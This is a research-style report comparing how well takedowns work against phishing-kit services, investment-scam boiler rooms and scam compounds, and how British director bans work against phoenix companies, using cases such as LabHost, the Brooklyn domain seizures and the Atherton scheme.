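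Repeated takedowns can still make the business harder to run. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy access to Tycoon2FA, the operator refused to deal with them without a trusted intermediary. This caution protects the service from the police, but it also turns away new customers.

### Outsider

The Outsider kit sent victims text messages about unpaid tolls, missed parcels and expiring loyalty points. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the security company Group-IB found more than 100,000 Outsider phishing pages aimed at people in at least 54 countries. The seller, known as ChenLun, ran a Telegram group with over 5,000 subscribers, more than 230 of whom had bought the kit.

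Google sued the group on 12 June 2026, and the FBI announced a joint operation the next day. Authorities seized the main administration servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and about $100,000 from payment wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. Google acknowledged in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that "litigation alone won't end this".

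Group-IB found more than 700 new pages in the month after the lawsuit, so the kit had survived. But 100,000 pages over six months is almost 17,000 a month, and a drop to 700 would be a fall of about 96%.

That figure depends on what the 700 were. Group-IB calls them pages in one place and unique domains in another, and it had linked just over 10,000 domains to the kit before the takedown. If the 700 were domains and the 10,000 also date from the six months to May, the fall was only about 58%. Either way, Outsider shrank a great deal in the first month after the takedown. One month is too short to show whether it recovered, and Tycoon2FA's figures for March were a poor guide to what happened in May.

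ChenLun deleted the Telegram channel to avoid the police, and lost the easiest way to reach thousands of potential buyers. People who already had the kit could keep using it. Three weeks after the takedown was announced, Group-IB's researchers received an Outsider text impersonating Singapore's transport authority.

Google had already taken similar action against Lighthouse, another kit for text-message phishing, in November 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese 'Lighthouse' Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* reports that the service shut down within days. The article was published that same week, too early to show whether the closure lasted or whether customers moved to kits such as Outsider.

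### A takedown that lasted

LabHost, another service that rented out phishing kits, closed in April 2024 and did not reopen. Police from 19 countries searched 70 addresses and arrested 37 people, according to The Record's *Phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost shut down in global operation*. Investigators linked the service to at least 40,000 phishing domains and about 10,000 users. *International investigation disrupts phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost* (Dissent, 2024) reposts Europol's statement that the arrests included four people in Britain connected with running the site, including its original developer.

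The police had also got into LabHost's systems during a year-long investigation. Security Boulevard's *LabHost Phishing Platform is Latest Target of International Law Agencies* (2024) reports that about 800 users were told that the police knew who they were and what they had done. According to PhishLabs, the police also used LabHost's Telegram bot to urge customers to turn themselves in. The administrators first blamed a former developer, then announced that LabHost would not return. About a year later, Intel 471's *LabHost* still described the service as defunct and reported that its administrator had been sentenced to eight and a half years.

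| Takedown | What accompanied the seizures | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Booters, December 2022 | Seven people charged or arrested; police decoy sites | About half returned, with far fewer visitors |
| LabHost, April 2024 | 37 arrests, infiltration and warnings to users | Still closed a year later |
| Tycoon2FA, March 2026 | No arrests announced | Returned within days, then shrank over months |
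| Outsider, June 2026 | A lawsuit and seizure of payment wallets | Survived, with far fewer new pages |

Judging by the table, arresting the people who run a service seems to work better than seizing its domains, as we would expect from the distinction between a front and a core operation. But there are few cases, and the police don't choose at random whom to arrest. LabHost's developer was in Britain, where the police could reach him, while Google says Outsider's operators are in China. The LabHost takedown also combined arrests, infiltration and warnings, so we can't tell which mattered most.

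Phishing did not necessarily fall when LabHost ended, either. LabHost's final statement mentioned Frappo, a similar service, so customers who still wanted a kit had an alternative.

Police can use infiltration to exploit this kind of displacement. When the authorities closed AlphaBay, an online drug market, many of its users moved to a competitor called Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly monitoring. In the booter operation, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, let people register and then showed them a warning. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but interest mostly faded within a week. They may have had a longer-lasting effect on trust, because forum users began to warn one another that any new booter could be a trap.

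Warnings alone have worked at least once. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Those countries provide a comparison group, which most of the takedown evidence lacks. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

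A general warning like this would probably be less effective against fraud. Many booter users wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal, whereas someone who rents a copy of a bank's login page knows what it is for. The LabHost messages were a more specific threat because they told each user that the police already had their name.

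## Investment boiler rooms: warnings, site removals and raids

A boiler room that loses its website still has its salespeople. Authorities have tried public warnings, website removals, server seizures and raids on the buildings where those salespeople work.

### From share tips to fake trading platforms

The boiler rooms of the 1980s and 1990s mostly sold shares by telephone. The operators bought a large block of shares in a tiny company, and their salespeople rang strangers and talked them into buying. These purchases pushed up the price, the operators sold their shares, and the price collapsed. Junior callers made a small first sale, and more experienced ones rang back for larger sums. The callers worked from lists of people who already owned shares or had fallen for an earlier scheme.

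This kind of fraud, known as a pump-and-dump, now also runs on social media. Group-IB describes a group it calls GoldBull, which uses deepfake adverts impersonating financial professionals to steer people into WhatsApp groups. There, a "head analyst" names a small company's shares, a price to pay and a target price. On 6 November 2025, the operators told victims to buy one company's shares at $24.79 each and wait for the price to reach $29. The price peaked at $27.87 on 9 December, when the operators sold. By February it had fallen to $14.27, so $10,000 invested at the recommended price was worth about $5,760.

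GoldBull's victims bought real shares through legitimate brokers, so there was no fake trading platform to remove. The group's fronts were adverts, redirect pages and chat groups, and it deliberately ran each advert only briefly.

Other groups invent the whole investment, as Corvane does. Customers of CoinLure, the second operation in Group-IB's account, go through a fake identity check and choose from several "investment plans". When they try to withdraw money, they meet a scripted series of obstacles: a minimum balance, "tax" and "insurance" fees of 10–30% of the balance, a compulsory account upgrade, technical problems and finally a compliance freeze. Once a victim gives up, the same operators return and offer to recover the money for an upfront fee.

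A group can drop a trading name and still use the same script, website design, vict‌ims' contact details and records of what each person paid. Group-IB linked one CoinLure platform to 208 domains built from 23 shared templates, with the same hosting and contact details. It estimates that the network took in $187 million, or about $900,000 per domain. Group-IB sells fraud detection and doesn't explain how it reached that estimate. But even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, each domain would have brought in about $9,000, far more than a new one costs.

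### Warning lists and cloned firms

Many financial regulators publish lists of businesses they suspect of selling investments illegally. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) adds an average of 100 companies, businesses and websites to its list each month, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). ASIC removes about ten times that many websites, so most of the sites it acts against probably never get their own entry.

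A warning helps only people who look up the right name before they pay. Regulators often learn a name from someone who has already lost money, so the first customers have no warning. When Corvane changes its name, the next customers search for the new one, find nothing and may take that as a good sign. ASIC also sends its warnings to I-SCAN, an international list, which helps if a group uses the same name in another country but not if it picks a new one.

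Clone firms get around the usual advice to check that a business is authorised. A clone uses the name and registration number of an authorised firm but gives its own phone number and website. Customers who check the official register find a genuine entry, which makes the fraud more convincing. ASIC also warns of fake registration certificates that carry another company's number, and of platforms that falsely claim ASIC has certified them. Customers can protect themselves by contacting the firm through the details on the register instead of those in the advert, but many won't think to do this.

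Cloning a real company gives that company a reason to complain, as it did when money-mule recruiters impersonated Draper Investment. A clone may therefore win customers' trust more easily but not last as long.

### ASIC's website removals

ASIC started removing scam websites in July 2023. The funding came from an A$17.6 million package for disrupting investment scams, according to the Australian Treasury's *Thousands of scam investment websites removed in takedown blitz* (2023). A contractor searches for scam sites and takes referrals from ASIC. Once it has evidence that a site is fraudulent, it identifies the companies that can take the site offline and starts the removal process.

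Most of the sites are fake brokers like Corvane. One of ASIC's earlier counts covered 10,240 sites, of which 7,227 were fake investment platforms. Without ASIC, perhaps only volunteers would do this work, if anyone did.

In 2025, ASIC coordinated the removal of 11,964 phishing and investment scam websites, up 90% from 6,270 the year before. It also took down more than 1,100 adverts on social media. Some adverts appear briefly, come down and return with a different look. Scammers also hide material that breaks the platform's rules by "cloaking", which shows different content depending on a visitor's device or location.

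Reported losses to investment scams fell over the same period:

| Year | Sites ASIC removed | Investment scam losses | All scam losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,100 by early November | A$1.3 billion | A$2.7 billion |
| 2024 | 6,270 | A$945 million | A$2.0 billion |
| 2025 | 11,964 | A$838 million | A$2.2 billion |

The timing is only weak evidence that removals caused the fall. Investment losses fell by about A$355 million in 2024, but by only A$107 million in 2025, when ASIC removed almost twice as many sites. Total scam losses peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022, before the programme began.

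Other defences improved at the same time. Australian banks were introducing checks that compare a payee's name with the account details, and telephone companies blocked 493 million scam calls in 2025. Losses reported to Scamwatch, the government's public reporting service, fell by 32% for scams that began with a phone call but rose by 22% for scams that began online. If website removals were the main reason for the improvement, we would expect online losses to have fallen more than phone losses. However, these figures cover every type of scam, and ASIC's programme targets only some of them.

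Comparisons with other countries are mixed. Singapore's total scam losses fell by 17.9% in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, so a country can cut its losses without ASIC's programme. But reported American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 24% to more than $7.2 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. Australia's fall was therefore not simply part of a worldwide decline, and its defences as a whole may well have helped.

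Some of the fraud may also have moved to other types of scam. Losses in the National Anti-Scam Centre's "other" category, which covers everything outside the five costliest types of scam, rose by A$290 million in 2025, nearly three times the fall in investment losses. Reports of job scams to Scamwatch doubled. But the largest part of the "other" losses was reported through a data exchange run for banks. The exchange no longer discloses which banks contribute, so some of the rise could come from a change in who was reporting.

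The centre estimates that its own, separate removal service avoided A$89.4 million in losses in 2025, or about A$11,900 for each address removed. At that rate, ASIC's 5,694 extra removals in 2025 would account for about A$68 million of the A$107 million fall. But the centre based its estimate on the average loss reported per address. To treat that as money saved, we have to assume that each site would have taken about the same amount again, and that the group didn't take it through a replacement site. We still need to find out whether the second assumption is true.

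The number of removals can also rise because fraudsters are putting up more sites. If every group had as many domains as the CoinLure network, 11,964 removals would cover about 58 networks. If those groups then spread the same customers over twice as many domains, ASIC could remove twice as many sites without protecting any more people. A more useful measure would be how many new victims each network gains per month before and after its sites come down.

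### The Brooklyn investigations

In a series of cases, investigators in New York returned to the same type of fraud over several years. In October 2023, prosecutors in Brooklyn began to receive regular complaints from Russian-speaking residents who had lost money on fake cryptocurrency platforms. Many had clicked on a Facebook advert with a deepfake of Elon Musk. A Russian-speaking "investment adviser" then rang them and helped them open an account and send cryptocurrency.

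The websites had different names but the same login page, and they resembled one another in their code, hosting provider and registrar. Prosecutors used these similarities to link 70 domains, which they seized under a court order, as the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Brooklyn District Attorney Eric Gonzalez Announces Seizure of 70 Domains* (2024) describes. More seizures followed:

| Announced or found | What investigators found or seized | Time since the last announced seizure |
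|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 70 linked domains | First seizure |
| October 2024 | A new platform, WhalesTrade.com | 4 months |
| December 2024 | Another 70 domains from the June scheme, and a mail server | 6 months |
| June 2025 | More than 100 domains linked to WhalesTrade.com, and 17 registrar accounts | 6 months |
| October 2026 | 241 domains and 112 servers | 16 months |

Prosecutors tied both sets of 70 domains to one scheme. They didn't say that WhalesTrade.com belonged to it, although that platform also used Facebook adverts to reach Russian speakers in Brooklyn. The October 2026 case probably continues the original inquiry, since it also began three years earlier with complaints from Russian-speaking residents about Facebook adverts.

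The gaps in the table measure the time between investigators' actions, and the fraudsters may have acted long before the investigators did. Some of the second 70 domains could have been online before prosecutors seized the first 70. *Brooklyn DA’s office disrupts crypto scam targeting Russian community* (Greig, 2026) reports that new sites kept emerging quickly after the seizures, so the replacements probably took much less than six months to appear.

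The seizures still helped people who were in the middle of being defrauded. Anyone who visited one of the first 70 sites saw a warning from law enforcement, and several victims who had been about to send more money rang the prosecutors. This is a big advantage over suspending a domain, because a Corvane caller can explain a dead link as maintenance or a merger but would find a police notice much harder to explain.

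The December operation also reached customers who might never have visited the site again. Prosecutors took over the mail server that the "advisers" used, extracted about 1,200 addresses and emailed a warning to each one. *Brooklyn District Attorney’s Virtual Currency Unit Developed New Technique* (2024) calls this the first use of the method in such a case. In the WhalesTrade.com inquiry, investigators watched cryptocurrency transfers as they happened and warned dozens of people who had just begun to pay.

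That inquiry also gives a rare figure for what a boiler room spends on finding victims. The group paid advertisers in Vietnam more than $1 million in stolen cryptocurrency to place Facebook adverts under other identities, according to the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Joint Investigation Disrupts Cryptocurrency Scam that Used Facebook Advertisements and Scam Websites* (2025). That is roughly $10,000 in advertising for each of the 100 or so domains, whereas the average malicious domain in Nosyk's research cost under $5.

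Action against the advertisers may therefore have hurt the group more than losing its domains did. Meta closed more than 700 accounts linked to one of them, and a court froze about $300,000 in cryptocurrency accounts.

In October 2026, investigators targeted the servers behind the sites because domain seizures had not stopped new sites from appearing. The Brooklyn office and the FBI executed warrants in several countries and seized or disrupted 241 domains and 112 servers. The group had used infrastructure in Ukraine and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The servers held victims' information, website data and the software that ran the operation, so this action reached much more of the operation's core than the first one did.

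The authorities recovered only about $300,000, but the Brooklyn office said victims had probably lost millions.

The seized data also showed that the group ran a recovery scam like CoinLure's. A few weeks after the original fraud, it contacted victims again and offered to get their cryptocurrency back for a fee. A takedown could make this scam easier, because customers whose platform has just vanished are likely to be looking for help. Warning everyone on a seized customer list is therefore worthwhile even when the site is offline.

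It is too early to tell whether the server seizures worked better than the domain seizures. The announcement came on 14 October, and Greig mentions no arrests. If the operators kept a copy of the victim list and still have their callers, they could rent new servers and start again. The first sign of their return might be a wave of calls from "recovery agents" rather than a new trading platform.

### Raids on scam compounds

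Scam compounds are much larger boiler rooms, and police can raid them like any other building. In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, and said it had found more than 2,000 people there. More than 1,500 people fled into Thailand over the following days. Emptying a compound can free trafficked workers, but other workers may simply look for another job.

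The most prominent person arrested was Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. US prosecutors charged him in October 2025 with running compounds that used forced labour, which the company denies. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 but sent him to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. An arrest can therefore remove an alleged leader without bringing him before the court that charged him.

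*Global task force dismantles 'pig-butchering' crypto fraud rings preying on Americans* (Koch, 2026) reports that the FBI and police in Dubai, China and Thailand closed at least nine scam centres and arrested 276 people in April 2026. US prosecutors charged six people, including alleged managers from Myanmar and Indonesia. *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested* (FOX 10 Phoenix) reports that 275 of the arrests took place in Dubai, and that three of the people arrested there face US charges.

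The other 272 may face charges elsewhere, but if most of them were ordinary workers, other groups could hire them or recruit replacements. Managers are harder both to replace and to catch. Earlier that month, the United States charged alleged bosses of compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar and offered multimillion-dollar rewards for information leading to arrests and asset seizures, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ cracks down on Southeast Asian crypto scams that used forced labor* (2026). The rewards suggest that some suspects were still free.

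Raids probably interrupt a boiler room for longer than website removals do. A group that loses a compound has to find another building, equip it, and move or replace its staff while earning less or nothing. In the break-even model, this greatly increases the rebuilding delay. But a group with several compounds can transfer its customers to another, and a chat worker needs little more than a phone and an internet connection. As language models take over more of the chat, groups will also have fewer workers to move.

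Authorities have also acted against businesses that serve many compounds. In September 2026, the United States seized parts of Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

There are signs, such as the Dubai centres, that compounds have spread beyond Southeast Asia, but little proof that raids drove them out. *Scam Center Strike Force Seizes Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (Alaska Native News, 2026) reports that American investigators have also sent a team to Africa to deal with Chinese-run compounds. These sites could have opened before the raids, or belong to different groups. To show displacement, investigators would need to find the same managers, software or cryptocurrency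 wallets in one place before a raid and in another afterwards.

American losses don't settle the question either. They rose by 46% in 2024 and by a slower 24% in 2025. The 2025 figure may not reflect the KK Park raid, which came late that year, because victims of a long investment scam may not realise for months that they have been defrauded. There are no figures yet that could show any effect of the 2026 raids.

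### What case records miss

Investigators usually need a complaint or a lucky discovery before they can open a case. By June 2024, the Brooklyn prosecutors had identified just over 20 local victims, along with others around the country. The mail server they seized six months later held about 1,200 addresses. Some of those people may never have paid, but the difference suggests how much of an operation can stay hidden even during an investigation. New York's financial regulator found WhalesTrade.com because the site displayed a forged copy of one of the regulator's own licences, and it might have missed a platform without the forgery.

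Surveys can find some of the victims who don't complain. In Australia's national survey for 2024–25, an estimated 71% of people who had experienced a scam had told an authority or heard from one. The National Anti-Scam Centre thinks many of the rest lost little or nothing, though shame may keep some people with large losses silent. But surveys miss people who don't know they were defrauded. Someone who followed GoldBull's advice owns genuine shares that have fallen by 42%, and may think they were just a bad investment.

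These gaps make it hard to say how often boiler rooms return. Prosecutors linked the Brooklyn domains through their shared login page, code and hosting. If a group changed all of these after a seizure, its next platform would look like the work of newcomers, and its return would not be counted. But prosecutors announce a second seizure when a group comes back and rarely announce that a group has stayed away, which makes returns look more common than they are. To measure the true rate, researchers would have to choose a set of boiler rooms at the time of the takedown and follow the staff, wallets and customers of each one for at least a year, even if it seemed inactive.

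## Phoenix companies and director bans

Under company law, a court can ban a person from running any company. Unlike a website takedown, the ban still applies when that person sets up a new company. Britain has had such bans since 1986 and uses them mostly against directors of failed businesses. Their record is a partial test of whether pursuing the people behind a front works better than removing the front.

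### How a business moves to a new company

A limited company is responsible for its own debts, and its owners don't normally have to pay them. Suppose a building firm owns vans and tools worth £50,000 and owes £300,000, mostly in tax. Its director puts it into liquidation. A liquidator sells what the firm owns and divides the money among its creditors, who get about 17p per pound owed, less the liquidator's fees. Meanwhile, the director forms a new company, buys the vans from the liquidator at a fair price and carries on with the same staff and customers.

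This is generally legal unless the director is bankrupt or already banned, as the Insolvency Service (2025), which enforces company and insolvency law in Britain, explained in reply to an information request. The tax expert Dan Neidle, quoted in City AM's *HMRC loses over £800m to small business ‘phoenixing’*, says a restart is a scam if the director planned it to escape creditors.

Restarting becomes abusive when the director takes value out of the old company before creditors can claim it. If the new company buys the vans for £5,000 one month before the liquidation, the creditors lose another £45,000. A liquidator can ask a court to reverse a cheap sale to a connected person if it happened in the two years before the insolvency. But the liquidator has to prove what the vans were worth, often without proper records, and somebody has to pay for the work. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's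 *Consultation* response to proposed reforms asks for dedicated budgets to investigate companies with no assets. Without them, a director who strips a company completely may be less likely to be investigated than one who leaves some assets in it.

Credit Connect's *Seven-year ban for cleaning director who used Atherton scheme* (2026) describes the case of Solus Facilities, which cleaned restaurants. By April 2023, the company could not pay its debts. That summer its director, Philip Walker, paid £16,500 to a firm called Atherton, which advertised an "alternative" to liquidation. He also set up a new company, Carbon White Group. In December he resigned from Solus, and a stand-in director who worked with Atherton replaced him.

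Between November 2023 and January 2024, Walker moved a net £198,100 from Solus's bank account to Carbon White, some of it after he had resigned. Solus went into liquidation in September 2024 owing £513,090. Walker accepted a seven-year ban, which began in May 2026, two and a half years after the transfers started.

### How far phoenix companies resemble fraud fronts

Solus's customers presumably got their restaurants cleaned. The largest known losses from phoenixing fall instead on the tax authority, HMRC. The National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024) cites HMRC's estimate that phoenixing caused 15% of its tax debt losses in 2022–23, or about £500 million. Scottish Legal News' *Insolvency Service to use AI to identify rogue directors* reports a later HMRC estimate of 22% of £3.8 billion, or more than £800 million. Both estimates cover the same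 year, so the increase doesn't show that phoenixing grew. Neither includes losses to suppliers, staff and customers.

Some phoenixing is much closer to consumer fraud. Ingham (2026), in *Insolvency Service puts phoenixing directors at top of new strategy*, reports two examples from the agency's chief executive, Duncan Beach. In the first, a small housebuilder sells a family a home it has not yet built, closes the company, walks away and then does the same under a new one. In the second, a hotel makes all its staff redundant and reopens the next day under a different company, free of its debts, and its guests might not notice any change.

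Phoenix companies differ from Corvane in two ways that limit the comparison. A phoenix operator loses nothing when the old company closes, whereas suspending a fake broker's website at least interrupts its income. The owner of a landscaping or cleaning firm also usually works locally under a real name, with equipment and customers that investigators can find, while Corvane's operators may be abroad and can put a stranger's name on the company register. If bans often fail against owners of local firms, they will probably be even less effective against Corvane's operators.

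### What the British authorities can do

The Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 lets courts ban people from forming, promoting or managing companies. The grounds include unfit conduct, fraud, certain criminal convictions and repeated failure to file company documents. According to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms Consultation* (2026), courts impose bans of two to five years in less serious cases, five to ten years in serious ones, and more than ten years, up to the maximum of 15, in the worst cases, such as when a director has been banned before.

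About 80% of director bans are undertakings, in which the director agrees to a ban without going to court, often for a shorter period. An undertaking has the same legal force as a court order. Anyone who breaks either can go to prison for up to two years, face an unlimited fine and become personally liable for debts the company took on during the breach.

The authorities have other tools besides bans, and each one leaves something untouched:

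| Tool | What it stops | Latest annual figure | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director ban | A person from running companies | 1,153 bans in 2025–26 | Companies the person runs through somebody else |
| Limit on reusing names | A director from trading under a failed company's name | 306 breaches put right in 2024 | The same business under a different name |
| Winding up in the public interest | A company that harms the public | 52 companies in 2025–26 | The directors, who can start another company |
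| Prosecution | Whatever a prison sentence prevents | 77 convictions in 2025–26, for all offences | Associates who were not convicted |

Of the 1,153 director bans in 2025–26, 1,044 were for unfit conduct at an insolvent or dissolved company (Insolvency Service, 2026). Of those, 773 involved abuse of Covid-19 support schemes. The other 271 were for all other kinds of unfit conduct at such companies, including abusive phoenixing.

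Only seven of the 6,274 directors banned between 2018–19 and 2023–24 were banned specifically for phoenixing, according to the National Audit Office's *Small businesses evading tax leave HMRC billions out of pocket*. This figure probably understates enforcement against phoenixing, because phoenixing is not itself a ground for a ban. Investigators have to prove other misconduct, such as taking company assets or failing to pay tax, and often record the case under that heading.

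The name rule, section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986, generally bars directors of a company that went into insolvent liquidation from using its name, or a similar one, for five years. From 2018 to 2024, the Insolvency Service closed 2,903 cases in which it had sent a warning letter, and in 2,333 of them (80%) the director put the breach right. Courts convicted 65 people of breaking the rule over the same period. But a director can comply by continuing the business under a new name, so the rule does nothing against a boiler room that, unlike a builder with a familiar name, wants to drop the old one.

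Winding up a company in the public interest is the closest equivalent to a takedown. Investigators examine a company that is still trading, and a court can then close it even if it can pay its debts. Courts closed only 52 companies this way in 2025–26, from a register of more than five million. Before reforms in 2023, Companies House, which keeps the register, estimated that 5–20% of companies were fraudulent. Even 5% would be at least 250,000 companies, or about 4,800 for each one closed in 2025–26.

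Striking companies off the register is much faster. The Insolvency Service's *Investigation and Enforcement Strategy 2026 to 2031* (2025) describes an operation in which investigators looked into more than 100,000 shell companies after finding links to money laundering, fraud and illegal gambling in South-East Asia. Companies House had struck off 15,000 of them by the time of the report. Like suspending domains in bulk, this removes many fronts at once but doesn't stop the people behind them from registering more.

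### A landscaper who ignored his ban

Neil Aldridge's case shows how a director ban can fail even when the person does little to hide. His first company, Neil Aldridge Landscapes, went into liquidation owing HMRC at least £82,650, and in 2019 he received a three-and-a-half-year ban. By then he had a second company, Aldridge Landscaping, which he had set up in June 2017 with himself as sole director.

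He should have stepped down from the second company when the ban began, but he ran it until July 2022, according to the Insolvency Service's *Landscaping boss ignored director ban and racked up £300,000 in unpaid tax*, so he broke the ban for most or all of its length. The company eventually owed HMRC £217,498, more than two and a half times as much as the first.

The company traded under Aldridge's surname, in the same line of work, and he had been its registered director for about two years before the ban. A search of the register in 2019 would presumably have found it, so the failure seems to have been in checking whether he obeyed the ban.

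The response was also slow. In June 2024 HMRC asked a court to wind up the second company, but the new 12-year ban didn't begin until February 2026. The first ban had expired by the middle of 2023 at the latest, so Aldridge was free to run companies again for more than two years. The announcement of the second ban mentions no prosecution for breaking the first.

Other directors have gone to prison. On 5 August 2026, a judge at Bradford Crown Court jailed Peter Etherington for 18 and a half months and banned him for ten years. Ingham reports that he had run the same publishing business through a succession of phoenix companies while under a ban, using other people to hide his role. Prison interrupts a business, which a second ban may not do, but Etherington was jailed only after he had repeatedly broken the law.

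### The Atherton scheme

Atherton, the firm that Walker paid, sold phoenixing as a service, much as Tycoon2FA sold phishing. A director whose company was in trouble paid Atherton a fee and sold the company's shares to a third party for £1. Atherton then paid the buyer for taking them. A stand-in became director, while the original owner kept the assets and appeared to have no further link to the debts.

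John Irvin, who ran the scheme, advised customers to remove all assets before the sale and withhold the company's records from the new director, according to the Insolvency Service's *Maximum 15-year director ban for businessman behind Atherton insolvency scheme* (2026). A liquidator appointed later would find an empty company and a director who knew nothing about it. Irvin received about £1.1 million from the two firms behind the scheme. Walker's fee of £16,500 was about 3% of the debts that Solus left behind, so the service was good value for a director who expected to go unpunished.

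The most prolific known stand-in was Neville Taylor. *Nine-year ban for prolific director in insolvency system abuse scheme* reports that he was listed as a director of more than 400 companies, and that Atherton paid him £266,914 to take over 12 that had stopped trading. Those 12 had assets of more than £8.2 million in their last filed accounts, but an estimated £676,000 by the time they went into liquidation.

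Some of the missing money may not have been taken, since a failing company's stock and unpaid invoices may be worth much less than its accounts suggest. But Taylor made little effort to find the assets or obtain the records.

His payments suggest a rough price for a stand-in director of about £22,000 per company if the £266,914 covered only the 12 companies, or less than £670 if it covered all 400. Either price is small for a phoenix operator escaping half a million pounds of debt. A fraud group setting up a new front every few weeks would notice £22,000 much more than £670, though it might pay neither if it could use a stolen identity.

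The authorities took the scheme apart over more than two years:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Courts wound up the two main Atherton firms and five associated companies |
| January 2025 | Taylor's nine-year ban began |
| October 2025 | Sisters Karen Mortimer and Joanna Seawright, who had taken over 138 companies, received seven-year bans |
| Early 2026 | Courts wound up four more linked companies |
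| May 2026 | Suzanne Harley-Davies, who failed to control two supporting companies, received a four-year ban |
| November 2026 | Irvin's 15-year ban began |

Taylor's ban is the best evidence in these cases for targeting people. It forced him to leave hundreds of companies at once, whereas a court would have had to wind them up one at a time. It also removed a willing stand-in. Banning a prolific stand-in can therefore disrupt a scheme, at least until it finds another.

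Atherton already had other stand-ins, including Mortimer, who took over Solus in December 2023, more than a year before Taylor's ban. By the time a stand-in appears on the register, the customer has usually moved the business elsewhere. Banning Taylor could not return Solus's money to its creditors or stop Carbon White from trading. Investigators have had to pursue the customers separately, as they did with Walker.

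Closing the main firms in 2024 may have mattered more, because it ended the service for new customers. The four companies wound up in 2026 could have been left over from the original network, so their closure doesn't necessarily mean that the scheme had come back. The announcements don't give the dates of their last sales. We also don't know whether directors who would have used Atherton stopped phoenixing or found a similar firm. Criminal investigations continue, and police helped search six addresses in the spring of 2026.

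### Do bans stop people from coming back?

The main argument for bans is that a group can replace a company in a day, but a banned person cannot get a new identity so easily. Anyone who breaks a ban can also face prison and become personally liable for the company's debts, which removes the main benefit of using a company. That is a serious risk for an ordinary tradesman with a house to lose.

Delay seriously weakens director bans. In 2024–25, an undertaking agreed before court proceedings took an average of 22 months from the date of insolvency, and a court order took 37 months. After a public-interest winding up, banning the directors takes about two more years, and they can run other companies in the meantime. Corvane's first front lasted five weeks. At that rate, the group could go through about 19 fronts in 22 months.

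Investigators also have to know whom to ban. The law covers shadow directors, who give instructions without appearing on the register, but someone has to prove that they did. The consultation cites growing evidence that organised crime groups employ "front" directors. In September 2026, the High Court in Manchester wound up seven connected companies after the Insolvency Service pursued criminals operating behind false company identities. In such cases, a ban on the registered director could punish someone whose name was stolen, or nobody. Identity checks at the company register, covered in a later section, are meant to address this problem.

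Bans are even harder to enforce against directors abroad. The Insolvency Service and Companies House have opened investigations into about 2,000 supposedly dormant companies with directors based overseas. A British court can ban those directors, but the threat of prison for breaking a ban does little to deter someone who never comes to Britain and can use another name on the next application.

Few people who break a ban are likely to be convicted. If the Insolvency Service kept issuing 1,153 bans a year with an average length of 8.1 years, about 9,300 people would be banned at any time. Suppose one in 20 of them, or about 465, were secretly running a company. Even if all 77 of last year's convictions had been for breaking bans, the chance of conviction would be about 17% a year. The real chance must be lower, because 31 of the 77 cases involved Covid support and many of the others will have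 been for different offences.

No official figure shows how many people break their bans. The published tables count bans and convictions, not what banned directors do next. As with boiler rooms, the announcements mostly cover people who came back. To measure repeat offending, researchers could follow everyone banned in a given year and compare them with similar directors whom the agency investigated but did not ban. They would need to look for businesses run through relatives and employees as well as new entries on the register.

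The government estimated the economic benefit of bans at about £90 million in 2023–24 and £36 million in 2024–25, and attributed the fall to changes in the mix of cases and creditors. This suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how much the banned directors had owed, which is a poor guide to how much harm they would have caused next.

Evidence that bans deter other directors is also "limited", as the consultation itself acknowledges, because many directors hardly know that the system exists. More publicity might deter careless directors, but it would have less effect on professional fraudsters, who probably know the rules and have judged the risk to be small.

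Many cases never lead to a ban. Investigators found signs of possible misconduct in 17% of company insolvencies in 2023. The same share of the 23,872 insolvencies in 2024 would be about 4,000 companies, around four for each of the 1,044 bans for unfit conduct in 2025–26. A liquidator must report on the directors' conduct, but directors can avoid this by letting the company dissolve without a liquidation. The agency then relies mainly on complaints and its own intelligence. It has had the power to investigate directors of dissolved companies since December 2021, yet only three of the 2025–26 bans concerned such companies.

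### Other laws and the British reforms

New Zealand makes it an offence to be a director of a phoenix company, but section 386A of its Companies Act covers only directors of a failed company who run another with the same or a very similar name. Britain's section 216 is similar. The penalty can be mild. The New Zealand Companies Office's *Conviction for Jamie Mark Thomas* records a sentence of 200 hours of community work in April 2026.

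Australia has gone further with its Treasury Laws Amendment (Combating Illegal Phoenixing) Act 2020, which makes it an offence to transfer a company's property for too little and so keep it from creditors. The Act also limits the backdating of directors' resignations and stops a sole director from resigning and leaving nobody in charge. The ban on these transfers suits phoenix operators' methods better than a rule about names, because they can't avoid it by changing the company's name. However, a stand-in like Taylor would satisfy the rule that a company must have a director.

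PwC estimated in 2018 that illegal phoenixing cost Australian businesses, workers and government between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. The estimate predates the new law, so it can't be used to judge whether the law worked. It isn't comparable with HMRC's £800 million, which covers only unpaid tax.

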